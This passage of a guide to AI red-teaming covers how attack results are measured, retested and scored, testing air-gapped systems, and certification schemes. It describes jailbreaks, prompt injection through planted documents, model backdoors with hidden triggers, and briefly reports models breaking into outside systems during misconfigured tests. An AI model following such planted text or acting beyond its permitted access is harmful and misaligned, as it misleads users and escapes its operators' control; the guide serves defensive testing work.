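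Such unreliable prompts are common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four fairly small models and found that 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance when the random seed or temperature changed. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), changing only the date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) caused up to 32% of reproduced jailbreaks to fail. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs even with random sampling turned off, because the way the computer grouped requests slightly altered its arithmetic.

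In a better retest, the tester sends each reported prompt many times to both the old and the new version. If the prompts keep working on the old version and never work on the new one, the fix probably works against those prompts. To learn whether the company has fixed the underlying weakness, the tester also needs new attacks on it, written after the fix and withheld from the developers. The report should also state how many harmless requests each version refuses, since a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

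### How results age, and when a fixed test helps

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The model's name may not identify which version the tester attacked. *Silent Updates* (2026), for example, quotes Google's statement that an auto-updated Gemini name "always points to the latest stable model". The rest of the system changes too. If someone adds a folder with the wrong permissions to the salary chatbot's files, the chatbot may start leaking salaries even though the model is the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security events and checking each update to the document index for planted text and permission errors.

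Replacing the model can also change which attacks work best. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models. Some pairs had the same training data and safety training but came from separate runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The same one of 91 attack templates worked best on both models in only 27% of these pairs. The figure was 67% for pairs that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random order of their later training examples.

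The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model worked about 93% as often on another model pretrained separately on the same data. If the same holds for larger models, an old attack set is still useful after a model change, but a tester who replays only last year's best attack may miss the one that now works best.

The strongest reason to keep scores is to check whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work, which is called regression testing. The company runs the same attacks after every change, with the same judge and number of tries. If the judge's error rates stay constant, they shrink the measured change but can't reverse its direction. A jump in the attack success rate from 2% to 10% on a large fixed set is a good reason to delay a release, even if neither figure is the true rate.

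*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. It also proposes tracking the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, for example from a refusal to an answer. This can reveal changes that leave the overall success rate the same, such as ten attacks that stop working and ten others that start. The measure doesn't detect when a harmless answer becomes harmful, because both count as answers, so someone still has to judge the content.

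A later tester can repeat a test only if the report records enough detail. The table below combines recommendations from Nguyen and colleagues and from Kaur with the causes of change described above.

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target system | exact model version, system prompt and its date, temperature, filters, tools, permissions, a copy or version number of the documents |
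| Attacks | every prompt, or the attacker model and its settings; number of tries; when the attacker stops |
| Judge | model version, instructions, temperature, cut-off for success, error rates on this system |
| Counting | whether the score counts goals or attempts, the exact numbers of successes and trials, how many runs were invalid |

The tester should also save the replies. If the judge model is later withdrawn, a new judge can score both the old and new replies, so that all the verdicts being compared come from the same judge.

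### What a severity score combines

A severity score rates how bad a weakness is, not how often an attack succeeds. The industry standard for ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. OWASP is adapting it to AI agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

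AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities. The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, including whether the agent can act without human approval, use powerful tools or remember earlier sessions. The formulas are:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

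In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over a long conversation. The CVSS score is 2.1 (low) and the factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With weak protections, the final score is 7.1 (high). Strong protections would multiply that by 0.67, reducing it to 4.7 (medium), though OWASP calls this multiplier provisional.

In such cases the score mostly reflects the agent's powers. If the factors add up to 8, even a flaw with a CVSS score near zero gets about 7.8 before mitigation. OWASP therefore advises limiting the agent's powers when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. But AIVSS may be less useful for deciding which of a powerful agent's flaws to fix first, because nearly all of them will rank as high or critical. The formula also leaves out the attack success rate, so a demonstrated attack that works once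 in a thousand tries can score the same as one that works every time.

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores or reading much into small differences within a severity band. Scores from different AIVSS versions aren't comparable. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent score. A weakness with a CVSS score of 8.9 came out at 6.3, but version 0.8 would give it at least 8.9 before mitigation. The CVSS score also depends on judgment. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that interpreting one of its components differently can change the score by up to 1.4 points.

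A "security score of 87" is harder to interpret, because each vendor can choose what to measure and how to weight it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), for example, ranks models by a weighted sum of prompt-attack success rates, hidden-backdoor success rates and training risks, using data from other publications. Those publications may have used different judges and numbers of tries, and the weighted sum does not correct for these differences.

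Even with consistent tests, an overall score can hide the weakness that matters most to a buyer. If a vendor tests for offensive text and salary leaks, with equal weight, it might calculate the score by subtracting the average attack success rate from 100. A chatbot would then score 87 if 13% of attacks succeeded in each test, but also if it never produced offensive text and leaked salaries in 26% of attempts. A buyer worried about salary leaks needs the leak rate rather than the overall score.

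## What on-premises and air-gapped settings keep testers from reaching

Some companies run their AI on-premises, meaning on their own machines, because they don't want to send sensitive documents to a supplier. An on-premises system may still have an internet connection, but an air-gapped one runs on a network with no outside connections.

A vendor's claim that its tool can run air-gapped doesn't mean anyone has tested the customer's system on its air-gapped network. The vendor could use the tool to attack a copy of the system in a rented data centre. A person with a login and a list of prompts could test the real system behind its air gap without any special software.

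A buyer can check the claim about the tool by installing it on a machine with no outbound network access and counting how many of its tests finish. The tool's own settings aren't enough to isolate it. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* lists five settings for offline use but warns that they "are not a network firewall", and that strict air-gapped use also needs controls on outgoing traffic. Even when a user turns off usage reporting, Promptfoo sends one message to record the opt-out. To check the claim about the system, the buyer needs a record of where and when the test took place, which versions ran and which accounts the testers used.

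### Four ways to connect a tester to a system

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor's cloud attacks the system from outside. Promptfoo sells a hosted edition that works this way, with no component inside the customer's network. Its owner also offers a managed service to large companies, according to OpenAI's *Red teaming*.

A customer can also run the attacks from inside its own network while the vendor's cloud writes and judges them. The open-source version of Promptfoo works this way by default. Or the customer can host everything, including the models that write and judge the attacks. Red Hat offers a tool for this, built on Garak after it bought the testing firm Chatterbox Labs. For an air-gapped network, someone has to download the software, models and attack sets elsewhere and carry them in.

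| | Vendor's cloud attacks the system | Runner inside, vendor's cloud writes and judges | Fully self-hosted tool | Offline bundle in an air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data that leaves | attacks, replies and set-up details | a description of the system, prompts and replies | none, if every model is local and a firewall blocks outgoing traffic | only what someone carries out |
| Models that write and judge attacks | the vendor's | the vendor's, though the customer's can take over some of the work | the customer's choice | whatever is in the bundle and fits the hardware |
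| Updates to attacks | whenever the vendor changes its service | the same for hosted attacks | when the customer installs them | when someone carries in a new bundle |
| People present | vendor's staff, remotely | customer's staff, with remote help | customer's staff, or vendor's staff with access to the network | only people the site admits |
| What testers can't test | parts with no outside connection, such as an internal document import | systems whose replies may not leave the network | attacks that exist only in a vendor's cloud | those attacks, newer ones than the bundle holds, and anything that needs an online lookup |

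If a system sits behind a firewall, the customer has to make an opening before a vendor can attack it from the cloud. The test then covers a slightly different network from the one employees use.

A runner inside the network can send out more data than the customer expects. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that the user's machine always sends the attacks to the target, but Promptfoo's servers write the attacks and judge the results unless the user sets up access to another model provider. To judge a result, the servers receive the prompt, the reply and the criteria for success. If an attack on the salary chatbot works, the leaked salary also goes to Promptfoo, or to OpenAI if the user has supplied an OpenAI key. Running such a test on invented salaries would be safer.

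A customer can also have Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks and use its own model to judge the replies, a set-up described in Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*. The replies then stay on the customer's network if the attacks are fixed in advance. But an attack that adapts to the target has to pass each reply to the model that writes the next message, so the replies leave the network if that model runs outside it.

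Some customers may try to protect themselves by telling the vendor as little as possible about the system, which can make the results worse. Promptfoo's *Red Team Troubleshooting Guide* lists too little system context as a cause of false positives. If the judge isn't given the rule that managers may see their own team's salaries, for example, it could report a permitted answer as a leak.

### What drops out when the cloud is switched off

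Promptfoo has a setting that turns off remote generation, which uses the company's servers to write attacks. The setting disables several of the tests that the salary chatbot needs most. These check whether users can reach other people's records, whether they can trigger functions reserved for others, and whether hostile text in outside material can steer the model. The setting also disables the tests for harmful content and bias, the medical and financial tests, and several of the more elaborate jailbreak methods.

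A clean scan with remote generation off may therefore provide no evidence about permissions or planted documents. The setting also leaves some connections open, such as telemetry and licence checks, and Promptfoo says it is "not a network isolation guarantee". Promptfoo's command for creating hostile documents always sends the document's full text to the company's servers, even if the user has supplied a key for another provider.

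These losses apply to the open-source tool. Promptfoo says its paid on-premises edition can run every test on self-hosted models with no outside connection. A buyer would still need to know which models those are, because a test can run on them but work less well than the hosted version.

Company firewalls sometimes unintentionally block cloud-based testing. Promptfoo's *Remote Generation Errors* notes that some block its service because it produces harmful text for testing. Its suggested remedies include asking the IT department for an exception and switching to a mobile hotspot. The hotspot would let the service generate attacks, but testers may not be able to reach an internal chatbot through it.

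Red Hat's tool avoids these particular problems because the customer supplies the models. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes how one model writes harmful requests and another judges whether the target complied. In the most elaborate attack, an additional model rewrites each request based on the target's replies. Customers can add their own categories of harm, such as, in Red Hat's example for a bank, requests for senior executives' pay. A company could test for salary leaks this way without describing its concerns to an outsider. Red Hat still classes the feature as a preview and doesn't recommend it for production use.

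The tool's translation attack puts requests into another language, Mandarin Chinese by default, to test whether the target's safety controls depend on the language. It normally downloads translation models during the run. On a disconnected network, the customer has to load those models beforehand or skip the attack. Red Hat's main score is the share of prompts that succeed under any attack, so skipping an attack can lower the score but, apart from chance, can't raise it. A score from a disconnected run that skipped translation therefore isn't comparable with one from a connected run that included it.

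Red Hat's tool also counts a prompt as refused if the target returns an error code. This makes sense when a filter blocks requests by returning errors, but an overloaded server returns errors too. A company running several large models on its own hardware may well overload it. Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts once each, and 50 would succeed on a healthy server. If a fifth of the requests fail at random, about 40 successes remain and the attack success rate drops from 25% to 20%. The tester should report errors separately and resend those prompts.

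### Local judges and attackers need their own error rates

A vendor might validate its judge in the cloud and then install the tool on a customer's server with a smaller model as judge. The product's name and the judge's instructions stay the same, but the published error rates come from tests of the larger model.

This can easily happen with the default settings of Garak, an open-source tool. Its general judge uses Llama 3 70B unless the user picks another model, and the judge in its test for attacks on an agent's tools uses gpt-oss-120b. At two bytes for each of its 70 billion parameters, the Llama model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is too much for many single servers, so a customer may switch to a compressed copy or a much smaller model. Both judges also run by default through NIM, NVIDIA's system for serving models, which can run in NVIDIA's own cloud. Someone who installs Garak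 on a local machine and enables one of these judges could be sending replies there without realising it.

Judges can differ widely on the same material. Gao's three small models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. When a judge finds no successful attacks in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.57% if the judge misses nothing, 0.9% if it catches 65% of successes, and 9.6% if it catches 6%.

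A weaker judge can make a system look either safer or less safe. Suppose the hosted judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones, while the local judge catches 60% and wrongly flags 8%.

| True success rate | ASR with hosted judge | ASR with local judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| 40% | 37.2% | 28.8% |

At a true rate of 5%, the share of reported findings that are wrong would rise from about 30% to 72%. A customer that moved its testing in-house could easily mistake these changes for changes in its chatbot.

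Gao compared different models, not the hosted and local versions of one product, so the results show how much judges can differ in accuracy but not how much accuracy a given customer would lose by using a local one. Running a judge locally doesn't in itself make it worse, because accuracy depends on the model, its instructions and its settings. The HarmBench classifier, which anyone can download and run, did far better in the same comparison, though on data that favoured it. A customer with enough hardware could also run the same open model that a vendor runs in its cloud.

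Some errors come from the lack of an internet connection. In *LLM as a Judge*, Burton, Shala and Das found that model judges can miss invented software packages. These are dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. A judge needs a list of real packages to recognise an invented one. On an air-gapped network, it can't look up the name online, so the tester would have to supply a local copy of the package index and keep it updated.

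The models that write attacks raise a similar problem. According to Promptfoo, a common reason for getting fewer tests than requested is that the attack-writing model refuses to produce harmful material. The tool requests five tests per category by default, or 100 tests for 20 categories. If the local model refuses to write 40 of them, only 60 will run. Even if the tests were independent and the judge perfect, the upper bound after a clean result would rise from about 3% to 5%. The larger problem is that a model tends to refuse the most harmful requests, so the missing tests will be concentrated where the customer most needs them. Local testing can help because the customer can choose a model without safety training, as Mu did for judging.

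A tester can compare a hosted attacker with a local one by running both against a copy of the system that holds planted flaws and no real data. This example assumes a 50% probability, before testing, that the real system has one such flaw. If the hosted attacker finds 24 of 30 planted flaws, a run on the real system that finds nothing lowers that probability to about 17%. If the local attacker finds only 15, the same result from it lowers the probability to 33%.

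The same copy can supply replies for checking the judges. People label the replies, and both judges then score them. The sample needs plenty of real successes to estimate precisely what share of them the local judge catches. If the estimate is 60%, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 successes and nearly 20 with 25.

### What each level of access lets a tester say

Two testers can work on the same network and still see very different amounts of the system.

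| Access | What a tester can establish | What the tester can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | what a user can obtain by typing | whether the model, a filter or a failed search stopped an attack |
| API (a direct connection for software) | how often an attack works over many repeats | protections or flaws in the application that employees actually use |
| System prompt and logs | which component stopped an attack, and whether the model received a planted document | what would happen through tools the test didn't use |
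| Tools and memory | whether an attack changes records, crosses permissions or affects a later session | weaknesses that only an attack built from the model's internals would reveal |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) | whether attacks calculated from the model's internals work | whether someone without the weights could find the same attacks |

Each row assumes that the tester also has the access in the rows above it. The added access makes a clean result more informative, because the tester has more ways to find a weakness and can tell a real refusal from an attack that never reached the model. But it can make a finding less relevant. One attack in Red Hat's tool replaces the system prompt, which an employee typing into the salary chatbot normally can't do. If only this attack works, the tester has shown that an administrator, or someone who gets hold of the API, could misuse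 the model, and the report shouldn't suggest that any employee could.

Each finding should therefore state the least access an attacker would need. UK AISI did something similar when it tested a platform used by its own researchers. It assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a machine, and tested whether an AI agent could get from there to other people's data or passwords. Such a test can show what happens after a break-in, but not how likely the break-in is.

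Many on-premises systems run open models, so outsiders can download the same weights even if they can't enter the building. They can practice an attack on their own copy as many times as they need, then try to get the attack into the company's system. Some of these attacks will fail because outsiders don't have the company's system prompt, filters or documents. Even so, a company that runs an open model should let its testers use the weights, since attackers can use them too.

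### Testing a copy of the system

Companies are often reluctant to let testers attack a live system, and testing a copy avoids most of the danger. UK AISI attacked a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, so it disrupted no users and put no real data at risk. It considered the findings equally applicable to the live platform. That conclusion holds only if the copy matches the live platform in every way that could affect the results.

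Safeguards can change even in the short time between a test and a release. The institute's experts took six hours to find the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside red-teamers confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not run the tests needed to verify that version. Its finding is good evidence about the safeguards its experts attacked, but doesn't settle whether the released ones work.

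A test copy of a document assistant has to use the same model file, software to run the model, temperature, system prompt and filters as the live system. Its search settings also have to match, including how it cuts documents into passages and how many it gives the model. If the copy retrieves three passages and the live system retrieves ten, the copy may miss a hostile document that the live system would pass to the model.

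Two copies of a model can have the same name but be different files. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* describes how a customer downloads a model on a connected machine before moving it to the air-gapped one. NVIDIA offers each model in several "profiles", and the software chooses one to suit the available hardware unless the customer does. A copy on a different server could therefore be a different build. Every profile has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, which the tester can use to specify the same profile for both copies.

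Comparing hashes is also the easiest way to check that other files match. Someone calculates them for the model, system prompt, filter rules and software on both systems, and the report lists any that differ. Comparing the systems' behaviour is a useful extra check, but it takes many prompts. A tester looking for a difference in either direction would need about 200 prompts on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that attacks succeed 10% of the time on one and 20% on the other. Comparing hashes would identify the changed file immediately, but wouldn't show whether the change matters.

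Permissions are harder to copy. If the copy contains invented documents, it can show whether the software enforces permissions properly, but not whether someone has put the real salary file in the wrong folder. The company has to check that on the live system. It can search the real index from test accounts with different permissions, which doesn't require attacking anything.

Test conditions can also go wrong by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In December, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that a set-up error in its hardest simulated company network had given the models under test more starting access than intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on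 Its Own?* (2026).

Testers can check for both kinds of error before they start. From the machine that will run the attacks, they can try to reach several outside addresses, by domain name and by IP address, and confirm that every attempt fails. They can then log in with the account the attacker will use and list the files, machines and tools it can open. If the list includes anything the test plan doesn't allow, they should fix the error or change the claim. The report should include the results of these checks, because readers can't otherwise know that the conditions were as described.

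### A worked case: an air-gapped document assistant

Suppose a company that runs power stations has an assistant that answers maintenance engineers' questions using manuals and incident reports. Some of the reports are restricted to senior staff. The assistant uses an open model on the company's own server, on a network with no outside connection. Once a week, someone brings in new manuals from suppliers on a disk. Engineers sometimes carry summaries out to contractors.

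The air gap stops anyone on the internet from sending the assistant a single prompt or thousands overnight, and it stops a hijacked assistant from sending files to an outside website. A test that spent most of its budget on attacks by anonymous users would therefore waste money. The remaining threats come from imported documents, people with legitimate access, and the software and models the company brought in.

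**Imported documents.** A hostile supplier, or someone who tampers with a supplier's files, could plant text in a manual that makes the assistant give the wrong pressure limit for a pump. A virus scan at the border is unlikely to catch this, because the attack is ordinary text. The tester should put a harmless version of such a document on the weekly disk and have it imported as usual. After confirming that the search retrieves the document, the tester asks the questions an engineer would ask. The answers are easy to check because the correct limit is in the genuine manual.

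The weekly delivery limits how many documents an attacker can try, but not how many questions retrieve each one. Suppose a planted passage has a 1% chance of misleading the assistant each time it is retrieved, independent of the other times. If an attacker sends one such document a week and each is removed after a single question, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 41%. But a manual normally stays in the index. If engineers ask 200 questions that retrieve the same passage, one document has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester should therefore estimate how many questions will retrieve a document over its lifetime and report the chance of success over that many questions.

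A canary server outside an air-gapped network would record no leaks even if the assistant leaked data, because nothing on the network can reach the server. The tester has to check the routes by which data can leave the network. One way is to plant a random code in a restricted incident report, ask the assistant for a summary to give a contractor, and search the exported file for the code.

The open-source version of Promptfoo is poorly suited to testing with planted documents, because its tools for this need Promptfoo's servers. The power company could buy the on-premises edition or have someone write 30 documents by hand. Writing them by hand may be better for a first test, since a person who knows the plant can tell which false instruction would do real damage.

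An insider such as an engineer might want to read incident reports reserved for senior staff. To test for this, the tester needs an account in each permission group and a restricted report containing a random code that no engineer's account should be able to obtain. Engineers can ask as many questions as they like, so the number of tries matters more than it does for suppliers. An insider who is an administrator may be able to rewrite the system prompt or switch off a filter. Attacks that replace the system prompt are relevant to that threat, and the test should also check whether the logs record the change and whether the administrator can delete the logs.

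An air-gapped network depends on outsiders for its software. Cloudera's *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment* tells administrators to fetch models from NVIDIA or the public site Hugging Face on specially connected machines and then transfer them by hand. Red Hat has customers copy models and software into a local store. Someone could tamper with a file before the transfer without connecting to the air-gapped network.

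If the file's hash matches the publisher's, nobody changed the file on the way, but the publisher's version may still be unsafe. A model can carry a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possible values, so a clean run of 10,000 ordinary attack prompts is almost no evidence against such a backdoor. The company gets more protection from choosing its suppliers carefully and limiting what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only read documents and write answers can't operate a valve, though a backdoor could still make it mislead an engineer.

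The red team's bundle of outside software and models enters by the same route as any other import, so it should go through the same checks, and the report should give its date. The testers should also remove the hostile manuals they planted from the index when the test ends. If one stays behind, an engineer could later get a false pressure limit from it.

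## What a certificate covers

On 18 November 2026, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). A finance director considering the software needs to know who the assessors were, which of BlackLine's agents they examined, what standard they applied and when the certificate expires, none of which can be inferred from BlackLine being first.

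A certificate can cover a person, a testing firm, a company's management system or a product. A supplier could truthfully display the first three kinds next to a chatbot that nobody has ever red-teamed.

| Object | Example | What the assessor examines | What a buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner | exam answers | whether that person will do the work |
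| Testing firm | Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | methods, track record, capacity and finances | what the firm tested on this system, and what it may have missed |
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | policies, records and how the company handles AI risks | whether the chatbot leaks |
| Product | AIUC-1 | safeguards, documents and the results of attacks on a named agent | whether the buyer's version and settings match the tested ones |

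### Certification, accreditation and badges

In certification, a third party states that a person, product or management system meets a standard. In accreditation, another body checks that the certifier or laboratory is competent. The UK government appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) for this, to assess the competence and impartiality of organisations that certify, test and inspect.

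For AI management system certificates, UKAS assesses the certifier, such as BSI, the British standards and certification company. BSI then audits the company that builds or uses the AI. UKAS does not examine the AI itself, and BSI's audit covers how the company manages it.

Accreditation bodies apply different international standards to different kinds of work.

| Standard | Who it is for | What it requires, in brief |
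|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | certifiers of management systems | competent, impartial and consistent audits |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | certifiers of people | fair and valid examinations |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | testing and calibration laboratories | suitable methods, competent staff and an evaluation of the uncertainty in results |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | certifiers of products, processes and services | an impartial decision based on an evaluation against a stated standard |

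ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard most relevant to false positives and missed attacks. A red-teaming firm that followed it would need evidence that its judge and its attacks are good enough for the job, such as the judge's error rates against human labels and a record of the attacks finding planted flaws. An auditor working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 needs neither, because the auditor reviews a company's procedures and doesn't measure its chatbot.

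A supplier might say that an "ISO-accredited" body certified it, but ISO writes standards and doesn't accredit anyone. The buyer should ask which body gave the accreditation, under which standard and for what work. It's easy to overlook what work the accreditation covers. For example, BSI has UKAS accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also advertises certification of AI agents in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, but its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover that service.

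A red-teaming company can also invent its own badge. Research for Ofcom on technology accreditation covered self-assessed schemes as well as third-party and mixed ones. If the company tests a chatbot and then awards it a "certified secure" logo, the logo adds no evidence to the test report. Buyers should judge the product by the report, and give the logo very little weight if they can't see the report.

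### People

Certificates for people are usually based on an exam. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the example of the Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner, a qualification that is accredited under ISO/IEC 17024 and emphasizes practical skills.

An individual tester's skill can matter a great deal. In FAR.AI's test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an experienced red-teamer's combinations worked about 26 times as often as random ones. A certificate that identified such testers would be valuable, but a general exam in AI practice doesn't measure the ability to break a system. A better exam would measure how many planted flaws candidates found in an unfamiliar system.

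Even the job such a certificate should cover is unsettled. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) drew on research with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. A single "AI auditor" certificate could therefore go to someone who reviews policies very well but has never attacked a model. The research also found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and offer little of practical use.

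The UK plans to build a profession from these beginnings. By June 2026, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, was leading that part of the work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Singapore will pilot a national accreditation framework for cybersecurity professionals in 2027 (Wong, 2026, *New accreditation framework for cybersecurity professionals to be piloted in 2027*), but cybersecurity is much broader than AI red-teaming. Until a more specific qualification exists, a buyer will learn more by asking who will do the test and what AI systems they have broken before.

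### Testing firms and the two CREST schemes

CREST is an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies. In the summer of 2026 it opened two AI schemes within about a month of each other, and their names are easy to mix up.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for applications | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| What it is about | how a firm uses AI in its own testing work | whether a firm can test AI systems |
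| What CREST assesses | governance, human oversight, openness with clients and the quality of AI-assisted tests | expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind conclusions |

The July scheme adds a section on responsible AI use to the requirements for companies and an annex to the penetration-testing standard, as Simpson (2026) explained for CREST. CREST had found that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI and that 85% expect clients to ask for more openness about it. That request is reasonable, because a firm that pastes a client's salary files into an outside model while writing its report could cause the kind of leak it was hired to look for.

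But a firm could pass the July assessment by using AI carefully to test ordinary websites, without ever attacking a chatbot. The first ten firms with a CREST AI accreditation all have this one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. If one of them advertises itself as "CREST-accredited for AI", the claim is true but gives a buyer no reason to think the firm can test the salary chatbot.

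The relevant scheme is the August one, which covers the whole system around the model, including document search, memory, tools and other software that acts on the model's output (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* adds that firms outside CREST can apply, but every applicant must hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. That condition is sensible because the break-in at McKinsey's AI platform exploited an ordinary database flaw.

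CREST assesses a firm's processes for identifying AI risks and the evidence for its conclusions, which should exclude firms that have neither. Tarre's list of what CREST assesses doesn't include a minimum detection rate or a maximum rate of false findings, so a buyer can't tell from the accreditation how many flaws a firm would miss.

Such a scheme can also cover report-writing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, a scheme for penetration-testing companies. The *CHECK Scheme Standard* has separate sections for the company, its testing method and its reports. A reporting standard could help a lot with AI tests, because many problems with attack success rates come from missing numbers, such as how many attempts the testers made or how many were invalid.

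### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Singapore set up its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) because buyers struggled to tell which testing firms were capable. When the government announced the scheme in May, the country's economic development agency said there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm (EDB, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, runs the programme.

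It has opened. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive named the first five firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* assesses firms on five criteria. The foundation checks each testing service a firm claims to offer against technical guidelines, such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also assesses the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, its capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Only firms that provide a testing service can be accredited, so a company that just sells a scanning tool is not eligible. Applying is free, and accreditation lasts 12 months.

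Only the first criterion deals directly with whether a firm can test AI. The others help a buyer avoid a supplier that goes bankrupt halfway through a job or takes on more work than it can handle. This is useful because a small company can't easily check these things itself, but a well-financed firm isn't necessarily good at finding leaks.

The foundation writes that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". An accredited firm's assessment covers an agreed set of risks at the time of the test. It does not cover later changes to the system, new kinds of risk, differences between deployments, or problems in connections to other companies' systems.

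That last exclusion matters for agents, which do much of their work through other companies' systems. Under CREST's August scheme, firms should be able to test connections and the systems downstream of them. But this describes what a firm should be able to test, while AI TAP's warning is about what an assessment covers, so the difference doesn't make CREST's scheme better. A CREST-accredited firm could still do a narrow test if the client paid for one, so the buyer has to read the scope of the individual test under either scheme.

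Each AI TAP accreditation also has its own scope. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that, according to IMDA's chief executive, firms are recognised for particular kinds of testing and accreditation doesn't mean they can test every type of AI system. At the same event he launched a new guide to testing agents, under which testers examine everything an agent does on the way to its answer. The older starter kit covers chatbots and similar applications. A company that wants an agent red-teamed should therefore ask an accredited firm whether the foundation assessed it on agents or only on chatbots.

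### ISO/IEC 42001 and a company's management system

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. An AI management system is the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which a company decides what to build and how to deal with the risks.

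Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks whether the company follows it and manages its AI risks. A certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

UKAS granted its first accreditation for this work to BSI, which announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025 and noted that it also had one from the Dutch national body (BSI, 2025). Before accrediting BSI, UKAS assessed its technical capability and its own management system, during and after a pilot. UKAS listed seven certifiers in the pilot's first group, including BSI, and said that 12 more were applying.

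Suppose the company with the salary chatbot has a rule that someone must red-team every new AI system before launch. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask for the rule, the name of the person responsible, the test report and a record of what the company did about the findings. If all of these exist, the audit goes well. But the test may have used 50 outdated prompts and a judge that misses a third of successful attacks. Repeating the test isn't the auditor's job, so the chatbot could still show an employee her manager's salary.

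The audit might find a different and perhaps more serious problem, such as nobody being responsible for retesting the chatbot when the model changes. A red team can easily miss this, because the chatbot may work properly on the day of the test. So a management-system certificate is evidence about whether a company is likely to notice and fix problems over the next three years, but only weak evidence about whether an attack would work today.

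Some security certifications include requirements about testing but assess them mainly by checking procedures. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, has drafted a requirement on evaluations such as red teaming. Assessors would check whether a company has a process for dealing with the issues found and how often it applied that process. A company could score well by responding promptly to every finding, even if the test was weak.

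The buyer also needs to check which part of the company the certificate covers. A large supplier can have only one division audited, so a certificate for its cloud business in Ireland is not much use to someone buying a chatbot from its Texas office.

### Products, and what AIUC-1 adds

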